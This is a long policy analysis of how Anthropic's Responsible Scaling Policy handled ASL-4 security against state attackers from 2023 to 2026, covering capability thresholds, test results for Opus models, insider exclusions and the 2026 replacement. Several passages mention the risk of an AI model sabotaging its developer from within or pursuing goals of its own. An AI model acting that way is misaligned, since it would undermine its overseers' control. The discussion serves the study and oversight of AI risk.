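Version 2.0 also made ASL-4 more important, because it narrowed what ASL-3 covered. In 2023 Anthropic had wanted ASL-3 to make theft expensive even for states. Version 2.0 excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would add little to what such attackers could already do. The exclusion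 is reasonable for a model whose main danger is that it helps amateurs, but it left ASL-4, which Anthropic had not written, as the only standard that could promise protection against a determined state.

Anthropic also rewrote the fallback, but only for ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to put in place. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the model's weights and would not train an equally capable model until the security was ready. This deletion requirement was stricter than the 2023 rule, which only required senior staff to meet and consider deletion. Anthropic expected that deletion would rarely be needed.

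This fallback would be hard to extend to ASL-4. Anthropic's example of an interim measure was to move the weights to an isolated network, which could stand in for a complete ASL-3 program. But if RAND's lists for the upper security levels are roughly right, an isolated network is one of the basic requirements for defending against state attackers. A developer that needed ASL-4 early would therefore have few quicker substitutes.

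Anthropic had dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause. It now promised to develop procedures for pausing and to tell "internal stakeholders" that a pause was possible. Warning staff makes a pause easier to manage, but it does not provide the money to fund one.

Anthropic's position on competitors also changed. In 2023 it had refused to relax its safeguards in response to other companies' dangerous models, because doing so would encourage a "race to the bottom". In version 2.0 it wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this created a serious risk for the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The argument makes some sense for weight security, since a state that can easily steal a similar model elsewhere gains little from stealing Anthropic's.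 But the clause also made the pledge depend partly on how well other companies protected their models.

### March 2025: thresholds for an unwritten standard

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) finally named thresholds for ASL-4. One of them, CBRN-4, is the ability to substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. By Anthropic's measure, a model would reach CBRN-4 if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons program. The earlier weapons threshold, now called CBRN-3, concerned individuals and small groups, few of whom could steal a model from a well-guarded company. Those who stand to gain from a CBRN-4 model include governments with intelligence services, so it makes sense to require security against states.

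The other threshold, AI R&D-5, is the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and Anthropic attached a number to it. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024:

4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training run) ≈ 35

A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth (35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold) within a single year.

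On these figures, a developer might also get little warning. At Anthropic's 35-fold rate, which counts improvements after the main training run, the 2023 policy's sixfold safety margin lasts six months rather than eight. At the pace that defines AI R&D-5, it lasts three months. By then Anthropic had already dropped the fixed margin, in version 2.0, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be.

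Anthropic still did not say what security measures ASL-4 would involve, only that they would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. For CBRN-4, it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and said it would explain them in "a future update". For AI R&D-5, it required ASL-4 security "at minimum" and expected that it might need something stronger.

Despite its number, AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, requires only ASL-3 security. In version 2.0, that ability was part of a single research threshold for which Anthropic expected to need protection against states. Version 2.1 split the threshold in two and attached that protection only to dramatic acceleration of research. A model that could replace junior researchers would be very attractive to a foreign AI program, but under version 2.1 Anthropic could protect it with defences that did not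 cover targeted state operations.

Two dangers from the 2023 sketch had no ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic had turned self-replication into a checkpoint that led to more testing, and it placed cyberattacks on a list of capabilities to keep assessing, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. Yet a model that finds unknown software flaws is an obvious target for an intelligence service, whose hackers could use it immediately.

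Under the new deadline, Anthropic had to describe safeguards "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. It could have met this deadline by publishing the standard the day before training began. It also had to predict that a model would reach the threshold, which is difficult before the model exists.

### What became more specific

The table compares what Anthropic promised about protection against states in each version.

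| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2.1, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three early guesses, including self-replication and a massive boost to a malicious AI program | Expected for the AI research threshold; other thresholds still to come | CBRN-4 (expected) and AI R&D-5 (required) |
| Attacker | State-level actors with help from many employees and the model | State-level adversaries | State-level adversaries |
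| Measures | A non-binding sketch | None | None until "a future update" |
| If the security is late | Pause training; lock down the weights and consider deleting them if the model has passed the level | Detailed steps for ASL-3 only | Detailed steps for ASL-3 only |
| Deadline for defining more | ASL-4 capabilities and tests before training ASL-3 models | ASL-4 thresholds before deploying a model that crosses an ASL-3 threshold | Safeguards before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold |

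Only the trigger became clearly more specific. This was an improvement, because nobody could have tested a model against the phrase "primary source of national security risk". But CBRN-4 depends on a comparison between two teams of biologists, and Anthropic would have to judge that comparison itself.

Anthropic's description of the attacker became vaguer after 2023. In the 2023 sketch, Anthropic at least made clear that the attacker might have many accomplices inside the company. Anthropic did not say in either later version whether ASL-4 would have to stop a state's ordinary operations or its top-priority ones.

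Anthropic broke no promise by leaving out the sketched measures. It had never committed to them, and it had warned that its guesses about higher levels were likely to bear little resemblance to the final version. But the sketch in version 1.0 had been useful to outsiders, who could ask whether Anthropic had begun building secure rooms or planning external audits. Version 2.1 gave them nothing comparable to ask about.

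The fallback is harder to judge. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and that general rule would cover a model that needed ASL-4. But unlike the 2023 policy, these versions had no procedure for applying the rule beyond ASL-3. That left the rule vague and so easier to reinterpret if following it became burdensome.

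### The dispute over the broken promise

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Under the 2023 policy, it should have defined ASL-4 by then. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in the online publication Obsolete, pointed out that the policy in force, version 2.2, contained no public definition of ASL-4, and accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises.

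An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After Obsolete published its article, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked. Mikhail Samin, who had repeated the charge online, withdrew it and apologised after an Anthropic employee pointed to the thresholds.

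Samin was right to withdraw the claim that Anthropic had defined nothing, but whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on which 2023 text it is judged by. It had met part of its detailed list of commitments, since it had published the thresholds but had not written warning-sign tests for them into the policy. Since version 2.0 it had preferred to argue in each case that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. It had not delivered what its 2023 announcement promised, which was the measures themselves, because in May 2025 its policy did not say what ASL-4 security consisted of.

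By then the promise was no longer in force. In the changelog to version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level in advance. It had a formal procedure for such changes, which its spokesperson cited as evidence that the company could not rewrite its policy at will. Technically, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than breaking it, but it did so less than two months before releasing the model that would have made the promise binding. Anyone who had relied on the promise since 2023 was no better off than if Anthropic had broken it. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was also a weak answer, since by the company's own record the promise ended five months later.

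Critics also accused Anthropic of hiding the change. Obsolete later clarified that the main version history did not explicitly mention it, but that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critique of the company, complains more broadly that Anthropic removed several commitments, including the planning for pauses, without openly acknowledging it. This is only partly fair for the definition of ASL-4, which Anthropic addressed quite directly in the changelog to version 2.1. The complaint about pause planning is stronger. In the changelog to version 2.0, Anthropic mentioned "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments and gave examples, but did not include the financial promise among them.

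Anthropic said it dropped the promise to define the next level because keeping it "would add unnecessary complexity", since capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Instead, it committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its reason for the change has some merit, because a model may be close to a biological threshold and far from one for AI research, so "reaching ASL-3" is no longer a single event that can set a deadline for everything else.

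However, this reason for changing how Anthropic sets its triggers does not explain why Anthropic had still not written the security standard. It had already tied two thresholds to a single ASL-4 Security Standard.

Anthropic gave a more relevant reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), after it had replaced the whole scheme. It had found specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". This is a good argument against a binding list, but not against a provisional one like RAND's. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". The timing of version 2.1 is consistent with the second complaint but does not prove the motive. The policies better support the first complaint, because in 2023 Anthropic had said that the work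 would need years of planning, and eighteen months later its policy contained no plan.

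## How Anthropic found that ASL-4 was not yet required

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for ASL-4 but no ASL-4 standard, so the promise would be tested only if Anthropic found that a model had reached a threshold. It had made no such finding when it replaced the policy in February 2026. The only higher level it had activated was ASL-3, in May 2025.

### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In the model's system card, a public report on its testing, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources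 scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis found that a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more added significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out CBRN-3.

Anthropic called the activation precautionary, but its policy left it little choice once the result was in doubt, because it had promised to treat a model as having reached a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. The preparation was more clearly voluntary. After releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next most advanced model even if the tests did not show that it was needed. It expected the first version of the protections to have faults and wanted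 to find them early. Anthropic could prepare this way because it had written the ASL-3 standard in advance, as a deferred pledge is supposed to allow.

### What ASL-3 security consisted of

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and described four in some detail:

- Anthropic limits outgoing data. It called these limits "preliminary" and did not publish the speed they allowed, but it expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed.
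- An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically.
- Company devices block software that is not on an approved list.
- Engineers who change code in the most sensitive repositories have to sign the changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes.

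About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5–10% its policy expected. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Partners that ran Anthropic's models on their own systems had to provide equivalent protection.

In its shorter announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that many of the controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organizations. It singled out the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting weights, and they are also the control with the most obvious use against a state program. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, though it set no date. It described the limits as a step in that direction because they forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. Anthropic still had to reduce the number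 of "exceptions and bypasses" to its existing controls, so even the ASL-3 defences had known gaps.

ASL-3 was meant to stop activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It also covered state programs that attack many targets at once with known methods, but not those that specifically target Anthropic.

### The insider exclusion

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly said ASL-3 did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 still had to protect against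 the remaining insiders, whom Anthropic called "basic".

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against, for example, an engineer with temporary access who wanted to sell the weights to a criminal gang. It dropped that promise in version 2.2. The change put ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 in one respect, because RAND's third class of attacker includes a single insider who already has access.

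Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. For CBRN-3, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen if someone found a general way around the safeguards than if someone stole the weights, and that the relatively few employees who could steal a model would not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, the ability to replace a junior researcher, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

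Critics objected to the timing of the change and the reasoning behind it. Anthropic lowered the standard a week before using it, which it had no obvious need to do if its defences already met the old one. If they did not, it may have breached its own policy between finding that it could not rule out CBRN-3 and publishing version 2.2. No public evidence settles whether its defences met the old standard. Anthropic could also have complied by taking temporary measures, which the policy allowed. The complaint that it made the change quietly is weaker, since it recorded the change and its reasons in the policy's changelog.

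The critics' argument about substance is stronger. Even a few thieves may spread a model widely, because a thief can sell or publish the copy. Criminals also often get into a company by hijacking an employee's account or bribing the employee, so a developer cannot easily promise strong protection against criminals if its standard leaves out the employees with the most useful access. Anthropic's two-person approval rule reduces this problem, but Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily, and the standard no longer required it to be good enough to stop such employees.

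Anthropic's stated reason for AI R&D-4 also leaves out how valuable a stolen automated researcher would be to a rival or a hostile state, even though ASL-3 had to suffice up to AI R&D-5. According to thezvi, the 2026 policy that replaced this one again required protection against insider threats.

### Which tests could have triggered ASL-4

Anthropic relied mostly on what it calls rule-out tests. A model that does badly on such a test very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that does well may or may not have it, and finding out usually takes an expensive trial with human participants. Rule-out tests therefore work well while models are weak and stop being informative as models improve.

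Only the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 capability thresholds required ASL-4 security. Anthropic tested directly for CBRN-4, but its own tests covered only biological weapons. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons, and the agency shared only general conclusions with it. For chemical weapons, Anthropic drew on work by the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

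For AI research, the system cards list tests for AI R&D-4 and an earlier checkpoint, but none for AI R&D-5. This is reasonable as long as the model fails the AI R&D-4 tests, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher is unlikely to double the pace of AI progress. But in the card for Opus 4, Anthropic called AI R&D-4 "ASL-4 autonomy", which is confusing because a model at that level needed only ASL-3 security. Much of the later debate about "ruling out ASL-4" in AI research concerned a threshold that would not have required Anthropic to protect its weights against states.

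Anthropic also tested each model's hacking skills, but without a threshold for them no score could have triggered ASL-4.

### Opus 4: a confident finding

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 capabilities in Opus 4. For CBRN-4, it had three kinds of evidence. One biosecurity expert spent two days trying to get the model's help designing new biological threats and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. It also scored 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because nobody knew what score would be worrying.

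The evidence on AI research was stronger. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the second of two internal sets of research tasks, well below the 0.6 at which Anthropic would have stopped treating the result as ruling out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic also asked four of its researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and none thought it could.

The word "confidently" seems fair for AI research but somewhat too strong for biological weapons, where Anthropic called its own account of the danger "preliminary". But the test results were at least consistent, and Opus 4 was not much better than its predecessor at the hardest biological tasks.

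Anthropic did not have to repeat the full round of testing for the next version, Claude Opus 4.1. Its policy required this only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, meaning at least a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 met neither condition and that the company ran some automated tests voluntarily.

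### Opus 4.5: results at the line

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, most of the margin had gone. The table compares Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the tests that mattered most. The Opus 4 virology trial results come from the later system card.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology trial: score with the model, relative to the control group | More than 2 times is an important warning | 1.82 times | 1.97 times |
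| Virology trial: critical failures per plan, out of 18 | Fewer than 4.5 is an important warning | 8.36 | 5.8 |
| Unusual biology questions | No agreed line; biology PhDs scored 0.14 on a subset | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| AI research tasks, second set | Ruled out below 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 |
| Staff who thought the model could replace a junior researcher | Ruled out below half, among other conditions | 0 of 4 | 0 of 18 |

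In the virology trial, people with PhD-level expertise had to write out every step needed to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average. Given the reported ratio of 1.97, the control group must have scored about 0.34, so the Opus 4.5 group would have reached the warning line with an average score 0.01 higher, a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the weapons-planning trial for Opus 4, the margins of error were ±13 percentage points.

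Anthropic described its thresholds as highly conservative, with some justification. A single critical failure would probably make a plan useless, and the average plan written with Opus 4.5 had nearly six. A good written plan may also be weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. But this time, the expert who tried to get the model's help with new biological threats judged some of its creative ideas credible. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign".

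The rule-out tests for AI research had largely stopped working. Opus 4.5 exceeded the threshold on most of the tasks in the first set. On one task, it made a piece of computing code 252 times faster. Anthropic's threshold was 100 times, and a 200-times speedup represented about eight hours of expert work. On the second set, Opus 4.5 scored just above the threshold of 0.6.

Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. Half reported that it had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought that it could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. Anthropic agreed, arguing that the model lacked the judgement and persistence to work with colleagues for weeks. However, the company thought that models with highly effective supporting software "may not be very far away" from AI R&D-4.

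Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had crossed neither the CBRN-4 nor the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling them out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The case for ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than Anthropic would have liked. It attributed this partly to its limited understanding of state weapons programs, about which much information is secret.

This finding may fall short of what the policy required. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-3 only after confirming that it was "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic found that Opus 4 was "still far" from ASL-4 in biology. Six months later, its main conclusion was only that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold, and a model can be very close to a threshold without crossing it. Whether this was a breach depends on what counts as "sufficiently far away", which the policy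 left to Anthropic's own executives to judge.

### Opus 4.6: a survey of 16 people

Because it was difficult to judge whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic made the answer matter less. If a model reached it, the policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the risk from the model pursuing goals of its own was acceptable. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, which would let it comply with the policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

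Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, contains the same commitment. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" assessments of what a model can do. It quoted that phrase again in the resulting report on sabotage risk, where it concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". In a post quoted by NDTV, Anthropic added that it already knew when it released Opus 4.5 that future models would be close to its threshold for AI research.

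Anthropic still had to make a finding, and its basis was thin. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's reasoning after the release. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, and the finding rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day may well know more about its limits than any benchmark can show. But these employees were judging whether the model could do a job at their own company, and outsiders could not repeat the test.

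In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, thezvi responded "Yikes" to the reliance on a staff survey, though he considered every other developer's system worse. He thought releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct, but worried that the process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for a future Opus 5.

Anthropic released one more model under the old policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026), on 17 February, a week before the new policy took effect.

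### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. One internal team tested the model and wrote a report, and another criticised it. For Opus 4.5, the company also consulted outside experts on the final results. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision before release, but did not have to approve it. An outside firm was to review the company's compliance about once a year, but Anthropic limited that review to procedure. The firm would check that a capability report existed, but not whether its conclusion was right.

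The people who decided whether a model had reached the threshold therefore ran the company that would bear the consequences. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organization GovAI, list this among Anthropic's own reasons for replacing the policy. In their summary of the company's argument, reaching a higher threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it, which could mislead the public about the risk. Companies rarely criticize their own rules this way, and because the criticism comes from Anthropic itself, it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's suspicion.

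If the incentive had influenced Anthropic's findings, one would expect the company to be more cautious when caution required less work. The record roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic declared that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 even though the model was below the company's lower line in the main trial, but this required relatively little extra work because the safeguards were already built. For AI R&D-4, the additional requirement was mostly a report, which Anthropic agreed to write without declaring that the threshold had been crossed. Declaring CBRN-4 would have been far more demanding, because Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 security, which it had not defined and had once said would take years of planning. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, despite a trial result almost exactly at its warning line.

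Honest testing could have produced the same record. Plans written with Opus 4.5 did contain several critical failures, and the warning line was meant to show that models were improving, not that one had reached CBRN-4. Anthropic also set the line in advance and published a slightly embarrassing result along with its doubts, and a company trying to hide that its model had reached a threshold would probably have done neither.

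These findings therefore show how little the policy could do to stop Anthropic from misjudging a model on purpose, though they are not good evidence that it did so. As the tests became less able to rule out the need for ASL-4, the decision depended more on the judgement of executives and staff, and a finding that ASL-4 was required would have been no less burdensome for the company. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Opus 4 before its release, and the American one also tested Opus 4.5, but neither had authority over the decision. METR published a critical review of the reasoning on Opus 4.6 after customers already had the model, and drew partly on impressions of it in public use.

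## Why Anthropic replaced the promise in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, before it had found that any model needed ASL-4. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such general rule. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for all leading developers. It specifies a level of protection against state attackers only in the recommendations, of which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

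### Plans for the company, recommendations for everyone

The new policy centres on a table of four abilities or uses of AI that call for stronger safeguards: making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, developing new kinds, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automating research. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan and an "ambitious" industry-wide recommendation.

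Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a danger is under control. It would like an outside body, ideally with government backing, to decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic uses its recommendations to guide its own planning and lobbying, but does not promise to meet them if others do not.

Anthropic's own plans are also less binding than they appear. In the table, the company writes "we will", but it explains in a footnote that the column only summarises promises made elsewhere. Some of those promises come from a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". The company grades its own progress on these goals and can revise them, although it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

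Anthropic also changed what happens when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, the company would have stopped training. Now it has to explain itself in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Each report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether its safeguards match the recommended ones. Anthropic may also justify continuing partly on the grounds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and its own models add little to it. In that case, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is stricter than version 2.2, under which neither had to approve such decisions.

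### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. That version was probably still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no entry on the company's policy page dated later than an August risk report.

Anthropic recommends the same level of security against states in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but it has changed when the recommendation applies. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since version 3.3, in May, a model crosses it only if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading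 specialists. Anthropic also lowered the required level of damage to that of COVID-19 or worse. Because the first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, it is not obvious whether a model will now cross it sooner or later.

Both definitions cover fewer weapons than CBRN-4, the corresponding threshold in the old policy, because the new table has no row for nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research twice, to settle what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress.

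The remaining changes mostly concern who sees and checks the Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees. It said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is sensible protection against spies, but fewer employees can now notice if a public report leaves out something important.

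### The two rows that concern states

Anthropic recommends security against highly capable attackers for two kinds of model. The table gives the wording of version 3.4 in short form.

| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A well-resourced team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist | AI fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
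| Attackers in the recommendation | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Groups with the backing of top-tier states; employees with the highest level of access |
| Recommended security | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Anthropic's own security plan | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Research projects on new kinds of security; complete logs of critical AI development, which AI searches for threats |
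| Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? | It does not say | It expects to lead the industry but guarantees no level of safety |

For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply its ASL-3 protections to a wider range of dangerous uses. It also plans to identify the most likely routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. In 2025, it expected a model that crossed CBRN-4 to need ASL-4. Under the new wording, "at least as strong", the company can go beyond ASL-3, but it could also keep to its plan while using defences designed mainly against criminals to protect a model that can replace leading weapons experts.

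The plan for automated research is more ambitious, but most of it describes work to do rather than a level of protection to reach. Anthropic promises to fund and finish projects that explore "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers. It could keep that promise even if none of the ideas worked. Version 2.1 had required at least ASL-4 security, though that standard was still undefined.

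In the rows on known weapons and on sabotage, Anthropic writes that it expects to meet its own recommendations continuously but does not guarantee it. It does not predict this in the two rows where the recommended security is SL4. Its doubts about what it can achieve alone therefore center on the protections that would matter most against a state.

Anthropic has at least become clearer about what it thinks those protections should be. ASL-4 had no stated place on RAND's scale, but an outsider can now compare Anthropic's security with RAND's published list for SL4. If Anthropic fell short of that list, though, it would only have failed to follow its own advice.

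### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic retained some promises to hold a model back, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the duty ends |
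|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs | When it matches them, or the evidence about them no longer holds |
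| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No fixed end |
| At least one competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make the argument | No duty to delay | Not applicable |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but neither of its duties to delay covers it. A single careless competitor near the frontier releases Anthropic from both duties, which is also when stopping would hurt the company most.

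The duties depend on knowledge that Anthropic may not have. Developers keep their security details secret, so "strong evidence" that every competitor is well protected would be hard to obtain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement. If it remains uncertain, neither duty clearly applies. Even when Anthropic must match its competitors, it only has to match their overall reduction of risk, so it could protect its weights less well than they do and make up for it by reducing other risks more.

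The duty to delay that comes with a lead would also tend to be short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs another 13 months to finish its defences, which was the shortest halt in the earlier example of a developer that starts on SL5 only when its tests give warning. Competitors would catch up after three months, and the duty would end with ten months of work remaining. The real gap might be smaller, because SL4 should take less time to build than SL5.

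If Fernhill, the invented developer, adopted the same rules when both companies had highly capable models and inadequate security, each would be allowed to continue because the other was poorly protected. If both were well protected, each would have to stay that way. The rules can therefore preserve good security once everyone has it, but they do not require any company to improve its security first. In Anthropic's defence, its old unconditional promise would not have bound Fernhill either, though it would have bound Anthropic.

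The conditions were nearly tested in November 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore have been about to develop a "highly capable" model. The duty that comes with a lead would still have applied only with clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, which is hard to show when developers are only a few months apart.

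### Why Anthropic says it had to change

The first reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, in which a step that would help if everyone took it may do little good, or even harm, if only one party does. If a careful developer pauses development to improve its security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful one can no longer study the most advanced models or influence the industry. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

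The argument has some force for weight security as long as a thief could steal an equally capable model from a competitor instead, but less when Anthropic has the best model.

The collective action argument is also only about pausing development, and a developer can build defences without pausing. Anthropic could have promised to reach SL4 by a certain date while continuing to train models. This might have been expensive, and restrictions on staff would have slowed some research, but the promise would still have been useful even if competitors had weaker security. Collective action is a reasonable explanation for dropping the unconditional duty to pause. It explains much less well why the company's own column contains no level of security against states.

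Anthropic also replaced the promise because the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. It had hoped that announcing that a model had a dangerous ability would persuade other developers and governments to act. But its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick biology tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

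A company can deal with an ambiguous threshold by acting as if a model has crossed it, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. It could do this because, in its own words, the safeguards came at "reasonable costs". Ambiguity becomes a reason to abandon the duty only when the safeguards are so expensive that the company won't adopt them unless it is sure the model has crossed the threshold. The ASL-4 safeguards might well have been that expensive, but then their cost was as much of a problem as the difficulty of measuring the model's capabilities.

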